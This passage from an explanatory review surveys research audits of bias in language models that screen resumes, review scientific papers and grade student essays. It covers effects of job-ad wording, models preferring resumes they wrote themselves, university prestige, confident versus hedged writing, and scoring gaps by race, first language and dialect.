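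The wording of a job ad may matter as well. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models that anyone can download. They told the models each candidate's race outright and asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how well a job suited the candidate. Each of the 20 jobs had two ads, one that welcomed people from underrepresented backgrounds and one that used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style".

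| Candidate | Inclusive ad | "Cultural fit" ad |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that ads with "cultural fit" wording penalize non-white candidates, because their scores fell further than white candidates' scores did. But white candidates had the lowest average under both kinds of ad, so the wording mostly removed an advantage that the other groups had under the inclusive ad, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi call "prosocial overcorrection". That advantage may be partly reasonable, since a job whose ad welcomes underrepresented candidates arguably does suit them better. A model that decides who is qualified, rather than whom the job suits, might react differently.

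With gender, the wording did change which group scored higher. Women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11 when ads stressed cooperation and support, but women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85 when ads stressed competition and dominance. The job titles also differed between the two kinds of ads, but women's scores still fell by 0.69 points when the models saw only the descriptions. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested the fall in women's scores but not the 0.13-point gap between women and men in the competitive ads, which could be due to chance.

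These results are hard to reconcile with those of two other studies. In the Texas study, moving the job to a mostly white school district made little difference, and An's results held when real job ads were added, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. Both checks used only GPT-3.5. Employers should therefore test with their own ads.

### Resumes written by the same model

Many applicants now use a language model to write their resumes, so an employer's model may be judging text it wrote itself. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models prefer their own writing, using 2,245 resumes that people had written before such tools were common. They had several models rewrite the summary at the top of each resume, keeping to a typical length. They then gave each model its own summary and the original, and asked it to pick the stronger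 one.

A model should prefer the better summary, so Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. They adjusted statistically for features such as length, tone, word choice and similarity to the rest of the resume. They also asked 18 people to choose the better summary in samples of 30 pairs, without knowing who had written which. After controlling for quality, they estimated self-preference at 67% to 82% for the major models.

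That percentage is a difference between two probabilities:

self-preference = P(model picks its own summary) − P(model picks the other summary)

Under the statistical adjustment, a self-preference of 82% means that the model would pick its own version 91% of the time when the two were equally good. The controls are imperfect, because word counts and tone are only rough signs of quality and three people per comparison is a small panel. Still, better writing could explain a preference this large only if the difference in quality were very hard to detect, both statistically and by human readers.

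It is less clear whether the models were recognizing their own work. Xu and colleagues also paired summaries written by different models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own, but DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own by 69% over Llama's and by 28% over GPT-4o's. Some models may therefore favor machine-written prose in general. If so, using the same model as the employer would matter less, but applicants who write without any AI would still be at a disadvantage.

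Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own resumes. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. The effect in real hiring is probably smaller, because the models received only the resume summaries, without work history or a job description. An audit that changes only the names on resumes would miss this bias.

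### Do small advantages for minority names matter?

Gao and colleagues argue that a screening tool favoring either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* warns against treating the Texas results as a "fairness fix", since they may reflect overcorrection. US law supports this view, because Title VII also protects white people and men.

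Rozado (2026) describes the opposing principle of group fairness in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Under this principle, treating people differently can be justified if it makes outcomes more equal between groups. For example, a small bonus for minority names might offset the bias of human recruiters.

A bonus built into a widely used model would be a poor remedy for hiring discrimination. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination is concentrated in a minority of large companies, so the bonus would be too small at those companies and would create a new bias at companies that had none. In An's results, the bonus also went to white women, while Black men were put at a disadvantage.

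Artificial test conditions might also explain the advantages, though Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps in more realistic tests. Models don't favor minorities in every task. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, such as how to negotiate a car purchase. The advice was less favorable for people with names associated with minorities and women, and least favorable for those with names associated with Black women.

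The size of the gap also depends on whether a model chooses between candidates or rates each one separately. Rozado had 20 models choose between two people for promotions, university places, mortgages and other benefits, and swapped the gender labels so that neither sex had better files. The models chose women 56.4% of the time. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny, and when the choice was whom to lay off or evict, the models chose men 51.3% of the time. Rozado cites earlier research in which models preferred women in direct comparisons but rated individual resumes almost equally. A model that has to pick one person can't call a tie, so even a slight preference can decide between two similar candidates.

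How much a gap matters depends on how selective the employer is. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap in Gao's study, but it called back about 42% of applicants, so the impact ratio for white applicants was about 0.93. Claude 3 Haiku called back only 25% of applicants, including about 28% of women and 22% of men. That gives men an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths cutoff. The gaps in the newest models Gao tested are much smaller, and most employers would struggle to detect them among their own applicants, though they add up when many employers use the same model.

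Human review may not remove these effects. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened resumes with help from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Age, disability and products in use

Far fewer audits have covered age and disability. Age is hard to test because adding years to a resume usually adds experience too. *Minimal But Conditional* found that models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, which could have looked like age bias. Most of the preference came from how the researchers had built the resumes, leaving only a modest effect when the prompt was casual.

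Wilson and Caliskan describe a study in which ChatGPT ranked resumes that mentioned disability in connection with an award. It ranked them first in only 25% of cases, although an award should help an applicant. The study used an older model and only one kind of disability signal. It did not cover employment gaps, which are at issue in the Workday case and may affect many more applicants.

The largest gap in the evidence is in the products employers buy. Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2024 that no outsider had audited an AI resume-screening tool for racial or gender bias, because most vendors keep their systems closed. Researchers working with one cooperating vendor found no adverse impact, but their result depended on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites research showing that vendors' claims about reducing bias often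 don't match any technically sound definition of fairness.

New York City's audit law has added little evidence. Gaebler and colleagues report that employers and vendors published only 19 audits in the law's first six months, and the law doesn't require auditors to test whether changing only an applicant's name changes the result.

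## What audits of peer review have found

Audits of peer review more often change the author's university, whereas hiring audits mostly change the applicant's name. The university has affected models' judgments more consistently than gender or race has. Most of the effects are small, and some studies report none.

### Universities, seniority and publication records

In the broadest of these audits, *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. Each prompt contained the full paper with one author's name and university, as in single-blind review. The models rated every paper from 1 to 10 under eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and Tsinghua, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as the universities of Lagos and Rostock. Each institution appeared once with a man's name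 and once with a woman's, both typical of its country.

The table compares the ratings that the same accepted paper received when it was attributed to a stronger university and to a weaker one. The results for rejected papers were similar.

| Model | Higher under the stronger university | Higher under the weaker university | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
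| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% | 5.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6% | 9.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8% | 9.4% | 77.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 2.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

All nine models favored the stronger universities, though the university usually didn't change the score. It mattered more near the acceptance cutoff. Compared with a review that named no author, adding a stronger university moved 16.7% of rejected papers above Gemini's cutoff, and adding a weaker one moved 10.3%. The effect of prestige is the difference, about six percentage points.

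Four of the eight weaker universities are in Africa or Vietnam and none of the stronger ones are, so the country or the author's name could explain some of the gap. But the gap also exists within countries. In Gemini's reviews, the Technical University of Munich beat weaker universities in 26.4% of comparisons, while Rostock, also in Germany, beat stronger ones in only 11.5%. Savannah State, a historically Black university in Georgia, had the fewest wins of any university in five of the nine models' reviews, so auditors should also consider what a university suggests about an author's race.

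An author's career could affect scores more than their university did. In 35% to 52% of cases, depending on the university and the type of paper, GPT-4o Mini gave a higher score to an author with 100 publications in top venues than to one with none. It almost never did the opposite. All nine models tended to favor the more established author. Gemini scored a senior researcher above an undergraduate in 40% to 48% of cases, but Llama 3.1 70B did so in under 10%. Gender had smaller effects that differed between models. For example, Mistral Small favored women, while Gemini had no consistent preference.

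Some reviews openly gave the university as a reason. Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

### When equal scores hide a preference

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. The stated score is normally the most probable number, while the expected score averages all of them:

expected score = Σ (score × probability of that score)

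Suppose a model reviews one paper under two universities and assigns these probabilities:

| University | 5 | 6 | 7 | Stated score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 5% | 55% | 40% | 6 | 6.35 |
| Weaker | 20% | 60% | 20% | 6 | 6.00 |

The stated scores are equal, but the expected scores differ by 0.35 points. This difference can affect real authors, because many systems pick each word partly at random. If this system picked its score according to these probabilities, the paper would get a 7 twice as often when it listed the stronger university.

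Macharla Vasu and colleagues calculated expected scores for the seven models that anyone can download. With Ministral 8B, the stronger university won 4.3% of comparisons on stated scores but 68.6% on expected scores. The researchers suggest that training models to behave fairly may hide a bias without removing it.

That may be true, but the jump from 4.3% to 68.6% is poor evidence for it, because expected scores mainly break ties. Among comparisons that did not tie, the stronger university won 74% on stated scores and 72% on expected scores. Even a lead of 0.01 points counts as a win, so the 68.6% doesn't show how large the preference is.

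Expected scores are still useful to auditors because with them almost every pair of reviews provides some information. If a vendor doesn't reveal the probabilities, an auditor can run each file many times at the system's normal temperature and average the scores.

### Prestige and the risk of rejection

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether prestige changes a recommendation to reject. They used GPT-4o Mini to review ten recent papers from PNAS, a leading general science journal. They combined each paper with 40 names and four American universities, two of them elite. They ran every combination 50 times, which produced 80,000 recommendations, plus 500 for anonymous versions.

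The model's rejection rate was 6.7% for anonymous papers and about 5.0% for papers naming an author at an elite university. Naming an author at a less prestigious university instead of an elite one raised the rate by half a percentage point, to about 5.5% by Howell and colleagues' estimates. They describe this as a rise from 6.7% to 7.2%, but 6.7% was the rate for anonymous papers. The model therefore treated authors at less prestigious universities better than anonymous ones, whereas Huber's human reviewers treated the unknown author worse than an anonymous one.

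Nearly all of the effect comes from the three biology papers, where the penalty was 1.6 points. Howell and colleagues suggest that a university's name is a better guide to research capacity in fields that need expensive laboratories, but three papers are too few to support a claim about biology.

They also had the model write 8,000 CVs for the invented authors. It gave authors at elite universities more publications and citations, and gave them tenure far more often, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. The model associates prestige with success, but the exercise can't show that this association caused the rejections.

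### Studies that found little or nothing

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that none of the five open models it tested had an affiliation bias. The researchers gave the models 200 published papers on organ transplants and had them predict which quarter of the journal rankings each paper's journal belonged to. They presented every paper three times, once with no affiliation, once listing the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and once listing the Walter Reed Army Institute, which was at the bottom of the ranking they used.

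The study's counts are less reassuring than its conclusion. All five models placed slightly more papers in the top two quarters under the NIH's name, for a total of 536 out of 1,000, compared with 515 under Walter Reed's. Chance could explain this 2.1-point gap, but the study was unlikely to detect a real difference that small. Its statistical test treated the verdicts as if they came from different papers, which wasted the main advantage of judging the same papers under both names. The models also judged the papers poorly, choosing the right quarter 25% to 35% of the time, when random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

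Shen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 judged 30 abstracts under 30 affiliations. Acceptance rates differed by 1.7 percentage points between higher-tier and lower-tier affiliations, compared with 12.5 points in earlier research on human reviewers. Alharbi found no effect of affiliation, but the two models in that study gave nearly every paper a similar score.

Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, had four models score abstracts from five fields from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They added either an invented CV, impressive or unimpressive, or the name of a famous researcher. Unimpressive CVs lowered scores most consistently. Famous names raised scores with some models, and impressive CVs had the weakest effect. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was generally the least affected.

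Part of this could come from how Sajeva and Merialdo selected abstracts. So many had top marks that the researchers looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth and decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. Unusually high scores tend to fall when anything in the prompt changes, and unusually low ones tend to rise. Adding a neutral CV would have shown how much the scores would have changed anyway. The fame test compared a famous name with no name, so an unknown name might have had the same effect.

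### Why the results differ

| Study | Material | Author details | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | 252 full machine-learning papers | 16 real universities | Score from 1 to 10 |
| Howell and colleagues | 10 full papers from PNAS | Four real universities | Reject or not |
| Shen and colleagues | 200 published transplantation papers | Two real institutions | Journal quarter |
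| Sajeva and Merialdo | 1,500 abstracts | Invented CVs, famous names | Ten scores from 1 to 5 |

The type of verdict seems to matter a lot. Two of the studies used GPT-4o Mini. In the one with a ten-point scale, stronger universities won about nine percentage points more of the comparisons than they lost. In the other, the gap in rejection rates was only half a percentage point. The papers in the rejection test had already appeared in a leading journal, so most were probably too far above the cutoff for a university's name to change the verdict.

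One study reports bias and the other reports none, but the choice of models explains less of this difference than it might seem to. Shen and colleagues tested close relatives of three models in the *Justice in Judgment* audit: Llama 3.1 70B, Ministral 8B and a DeepSeek model. The gaps for those three ranged from 0.6 to 3.4 points on accepted papers. A gap of 2.1 points would fit in that range, although the two studies use different measures.

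The field is also a weak explanation, since the only penalty in the PNAS test was in biology, while the study of transplantation found no significant effect. The length of the material may matter more, because an author's CV can be longer than an abstract, but a name and a university take up one line of a full paper.

Most of the institutions in these audits were real, so the models could use whatever they had learned about those institutions. An invented institution, such as those Peters and Ceci used, would test only how a judge treats an unfamiliar name.

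Larger models may also have different preferences from small ones. In a related experiment, *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) had models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored people from the Global South, mainly those from low-income countries, while two small open models favored the Global North. When only one person asked, all five models approved every request.

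The reversal is a reason not to assume that small models' biases carry over to large ones, although sharing an article is a different task from reviewing one. Most of the review audits used small or old models. Popov's filename test used current ones and found almost no average gap between a Chinese and a Russian name, but it didn't test universities.

### Confident and cautious writing

Some of the same researchers then tested whether models react to how a paper is written. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 anonymized ICLR 2026 submissions in four ways. Two versions imitated native and non-native English, and two expressed high and low confidence. The non-native versions used a narrower range of words and phrases but contained no deliberate errors. Six models reviewed every version.

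The rewriting instructions prohibited any change to facts, results or technical terms, and the researchers checked how closely the rewritten versions matched the originals. Depending on the version, between 57% and 80% of the sentences were unchanged. Similarity in meaning and vocabulary was above 0.99 out of 1 on every measure. A stricter measure of factual consistency ranged from 0.895 to 0.982. The low-confidence versions scored lowest, but their score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed words that express doubt or certainty.

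The table gives each model's average score for the original papers and the two confidence versions. The last two columns show the share of papers that scored above the acceptance cutoff in only one of those versions.

| Model | Original | Confident | Hedged | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
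| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models significantly preferred the confident version to the hedged one. Claude scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%. Gemma's and Qwen's decisions hardly changed, however, because they scored nearly every paper above the cutoff. Gemini's scores varied by more than a point when it reviewed the same paper again, which helps explain why its decisions often changed in both directions.

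The scores for the original papers suggest that models mostly penalize hedging, rather than reward confident rhetoric as Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions above the originals, by about 0.1 points. Gemini scored the confident versions 0.55 points below the originals, so something else about the rewriting lowered its scores more than the hedging did.

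Another test also suggests that hedging lowers scores. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions, all three models they tested gave lower scores. Removing words such as "clearly" lowered scores significantly only with Claude. Adding such words to the hedged versions lowered scores further, perhaps because the text then sounded both doubtful and certain.

No model gave native English significantly higher overall scores than non-native English, although four rated the native versions slightly higher for clarity. To check that the test could detect a bias, the researchers told the models to give substantial weight to writing style, and four of the six then scored the native versions significantly higher. This makes the original result more credible, but the test covered only fluent, grammatical English, so papers with language errors might still score lower.

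### Is hedging irrelevant to quality?

Hedging is harder to separate from content than spelling or vocabulary is. The claim that a method "may improve" accuracy is weaker than the claim that it "improves" accuracy. If researchers choose such words carefully, a reviewer can reasonably treat the wording as information about the evidence.

The hedged versions also went far beyond ordinary caution, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals. In the researchers' example, "We therefore evaluate" became "We therefore attempt to assess", which could make a reader wonder whether the attempt succeeded. Human reviewers might mark such a paper down too, but the researchers didn't ask any to read the rewritten versions.

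Even so, some of the penalty looks unjustified. All six models gave the confident versions higher marks for evidence and soundness, although the experiments and results were the same. A careful reviewer might object to a timid conclusion but would judge the evidence from the data. The penalty could also disadvantage some groups of authors, because linguistic research had found that native and non-native writers express certainty differently.

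A fairer test would keep the amount of hedging within the range found in real papers and have experts confirm that each claim still fits the evidence. It should also include papers that claim more than their data support. A good judge would score these papers lower for overclaiming, which would distinguish it from one that simply favors confident wording.

### Do AI-assisted reviews favor AI-assisted papers?

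When authors and reviewers both use AI, the reviews might favor papers that sound like them. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They estimated how much of each text came from a language model by its word frequencies, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

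| | Other reviews | AI-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to all papers, but they seemed to give AI-assisted papers an extra 0.38 points. Adjusting for research area barely changed this figure.

The extra leniency mostly disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review, it fell to 0.10 points, which could be due to chance. Among accepted papers, the regression that adjusted for research area also found no significant effect.

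Paper quality seems to be the explanation. For papers that another reviewer had rated 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviews did, but the gap closed for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of that weak group and only 2.2% of the strongest one, so they benefited more often from a general leniency toward weak papers.

A modest preference for AI-assisted papers remains possible. One of the analyses still found extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers of middling quality, and the within-paper comparisons included only about 65 AI-assisted papers at each middling quality level. Comparing reviews of the same paper also can't rule out that people who use AI for their reviews are more lenient to begin with.

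To separate the model's effect from that of the person using it, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews. It rated AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and other papers 1.62 points higher. But GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, so its scores exceeded human scores most for the papers that human reviewers rated lowest. Any group whose papers human reviewers rate low would therefore show a larger gap, even if the model did not favor it. Auditors should compare papers of similar quality before concluding that a model favors a group.

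GPT-4o was much harsher as an editor than as a reviewer. When it read the human reviews and decided whether to accept each paper, it accepted 19.1% of 230 papers, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. Testing a model as a reviewer therefore can't show how it would behave as an editor.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports real favoritism in a simulation where language models did both the research and the reviewing. The reviewing models overrated papers written by models and undervalued critical work by people, partly because of the language the papers used. This is compatible with Sharma's result because the AI-assisted reviews in Sharma's data came from people, who could correct or ignore the model's suggestions.

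A more direct test would be to have a model review the same paper before and after AI editing. *Style over Substance?* allows a rough version of this test because it includes both original papers and AI rewrites. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Claude Opus 5's confident rewrites 0.10 points lower than the originals, so it showed no preference for its own family's edits. But about 80% of the sentences in those rewrites were unchanged, and the original authors may have used AI too.

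## What audits of grading have found

Grading is the hardest of the three cases to audit because language is often part of what the grader assesses. Unlike a recruiter who marks an applicant down for a name, a writing teacher who marks a student down for grammar may have a good reason. Deducting marks for grammar would be wrong in a mathematics test, where "He done more than Andre" can be just as correct an answer as "He did more than Andre".

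### Deciding what the test measures

Testing specialists start by defining the skill a test should measure, which they call the construct. *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) describes language differences as "construct-irrelevant" if they have no direct connection to that skill, such as a spelling mistake in a science answer. The same mistake is relevant in a spelling test. Many essay rubrics cover both ideas and language. Scoring the two separately helps because grammar mistakes can then lower the language mark without affecting the mark for ideas.

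The next step is to compare students of equal skill, as in the checks for differential item functioning described earlier. For essays, the measure of skill is usually a human score. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* requires a model to be about equally accurate for every group and not to score any group systematically above or below human raters.

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) studied 541 essays by third and fourth graders in one US school district, many of whom were still learning English. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and PEG, an older scoring engine, scored the essays. Compared with human scores, PEG's total scores were significantly less accurate for English learners than for other students, while the language models' were not. When Huang and Wilson compared students with the same human score, all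 three language models showed a significant difference between the two groups, and PEG no longer did.

Being an English learner had a small effect, explaining 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the gaps between the models' total scores and the human ones. This statistic doesn't show which group benefited. GPT-4o also showed an effect in its marks for ideas, where grammar should matter least. But on the 57 essays that two people scored, the human raters disagreed more about English learners' ideas than about other students'.

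### Essay scores by race and ethnicity

In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. Expert raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o used the same scoring guide and was not told the students' race. Its scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 from the human raters. On average, it scored White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the human raters did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower (3.2 compared with 4.3).

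GPT-4o rarely gave high marks, which might explain Asian Americans' extra loss. It gave only three sixes, while human raters gave 732. Asian Americans were the strongest writers in the collection, so a shortage of high marks would lower their scores the most. Human raters scored them 0.6 points above the overall average, and GPT-4o scored them 0.4 points above it. A model that moved every score a third of the way toward the average would produce that result without any racial bias.

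This explanation doesn't fit the other groups as well. A reader of the article calculated that GPT-4o's scores were 73% of the human scores for Black and Hispanic students, 75% for Asian Americans and 77% for white students. Black, Hispanic and white students all lost about the same number of points, so the lower percentage means that Black and Hispanic students had lower human scores than white students. If GPT-4o had only pulled scores toward the average, Black and Hispanic students should have lost fewer points. Comparing essays with the same human score would be a better test, but the article doesn't report that comparison.

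The penalty may also depend on the prompt. Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o no graded examples. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (2025), Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues gave it a sample essay for each score and told it how common each score was. On about 5,200 other essays, its average score for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the human raters' average, and the differences for other groups were small. But GPT-4o gave mostly threes and fours and no sixes, and such bunching can make group averages look more alike.

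GPT-4o scored Asian and Pacific Islander students 0.71 standard deviations above Black students. The human raters, who had received anti-bias training, also scored Black students lower. Burleigh and colleagues note that unequal schooling may explain this gap. If the raters were biased instead, comparing the model's scores with theirs would not reveal that bias.

Other scoring software has erred in the opposite direction. In *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026), small models trained on student essays tended to score Asian and Pacific Islander students higher than human raters did. Adding essays written by GPT-4 or GPT-4o to the training data reduced the gap on all seven essay topics, though each topic's test set included at most a few dozen essays by these students. ETS's older engine, e-rater, also gave inflated scores to some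 East Asian students taking an English test, possibly because they had memorized well-structured paragraphs. A school therefore can't assume that a new scoring system will be biased in the same direction as the old one.

### First languages in an English test

The TOEFL tests the English of people who grew up speaking other languages. Weaker English should get a lower score, but equally good essays should get equal scores regardless of the writer's first language. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 27B scores essays this way. He trained the open model on 480 scored essays, then had it score 12,100 other TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages.

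The public data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed compared the model's scores within each band. Speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher on average than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean in all three bands. The gap was 0.21 points among low-band essays and about 0.3 points in the other two bands. The model placed 52% of the European group's low-band essays in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

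The table shows how the model scored each language's speakers compared with other essays in the same band, in standard deviations.

| First language | Share of essays that human raters put in the high band | Model's score compared with others in the band |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
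| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

Gayed ruled out the explanation that the model favored the language groups whose essays were most common in its training data. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of the training essays, but the model scored one group low and the other high. He could not tell whether the remaining gap was bias or a real difference in quality. The high band covers scores from 4 to 5, so German speakers' essays in that band might mostly deserve a 5 and Japanese speakers' a 4.

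A real difference in quality would explain the table well. The two columns have a correlation of about 0.94, so the model was most generous to the groups that human raters had scored highest. Region is a weaker explanation, because Hindi speakers did nearly as well as French speakers and Italian speakers gained nothing.

Errors in the human scores would also produce a gap of this kind. Suppose a rater gives two essays a 3.5, one from a group that averages 4 and the other from a group that averages 3. Because every rating includes some random error, the first essay's score is probably a little too low and the second's a little too high. A perfectly fair model would therefore score the first essay higher, on average. Any audit that matches students by a single human score has this problem when the groups differ in average skill.

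None of this proves the model is fair, because a model that penalized minor slips in English too heavily would also favor the stronger groups. Gayed says that settling the question would take either ETS's original scores or a second human rating of some essays. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) offers some other evidence of bias against non-native writers. It found that on some sets of essays, GPT-4o's scoring errors for these writers were larger when it could identify them as non-native.

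### Rewriting the same answer

Researchers can avoid having to match students by changing the wording of an answer and keeping its content the same. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They then made 180 altered answers by rewriting each original in three ways, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalize grammar, style or informal language. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

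| Change to the essay | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant, a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing when Qwen graded mathematics. It would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as grading becomes more subjective. That is plausible, but both models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks, so a small bias might not have shown up.

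The essay result depends on whether the rewriting preserved the content. Rewriting a careful argument in slang can remove some of its precision, even though the same change leaves a mathematical step like "subtract 5 from both sides" intact. Jadhav and colleagues wrote all the versions themselves and did not report having independent graders compare them. Their sample of 20 essays is also small, though losses of more than a point are too large and consistent to be chance.

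Meng and colleagues used a much larger set of 5,875 real essays by students in grades 7 to 10. Their software inserted spelling errors, Spanish nouns, Spanish words that resemble English ones, or phrases that mixed the two languages, such as "en la Earth". GPT-4o was told to ignore language errors and score the content of each essay from 0 to 100. It also scored every original twice, which showed how much scores varied for the same essay.

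The changes lowered scores on average among the better three quarters of the essays, and the best essays lost the most. Spelling errors had the largest effect, partly because any word could be misspelled, while only nouns could be replaced with Spanish ones. In the weakest quarter, the average changes were small, but individual scores became much less predictable. After software replaced some English words with similar Spanish ones, one essay rose from 15 to 60 and another fell from 45 to 0.

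Meng and colleagues warn that their changes may not be realistic. Bilingual students don't switch languages at random words, and some versions had errors in 80% of the places where the software could insert them. A human grader might also struggle to follow an essay with that many misspelled words. This study and the one by Jadhav and colleagues both show that telling a model to ignore language is not enough, but neither tested the models without that instruction, so the instruction may have helped somewhat.

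Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues got a different result with real dialect in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*. They collected 394 answers that students had typed into an online mathematics platform, each containing a grammatical feature of African American Vernacular English, such as a double negative or "they be similar". They changed that feature to standard English and had GPT-4o score both versions from 0 to 4. The originals scored 0.02 points lower on average, with an interval from 0.13 points lower to 0.09 points higher.

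This is reassuring about a single feature, but most of the corrected answers still contained other nonstandard grammar, misspellings or missing punctuation. The average score was only about 1.4, so a penalty could not have lowered many of the scores by much. The interval is about as wide as it would be if the two versions came from different students, so an analysis that made full use of the pairs might have ruled out smaller penalties.

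Even experts can accidentally change the meaning of an answer when they correct it. One student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars", and the corrected version said that anyone could pay more than $12, which is the opposite of what the student probably meant.

Siedahmed and colleagues also tried listing the dialect features in the prompt and instructing GPT-4o not to penalize them. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the originals and 0.26 for the corrected versions. But this prompt also no longer required a complete explanation for full marks, which could account for much of the increase in both.

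Human graders are not a reliable standard for these audits. Siedahmed and colleagues describe earlier research in which people penalized dialect grammar in an essay more heavily than bad writing, and GPT-4 was slightly less biased than they were.

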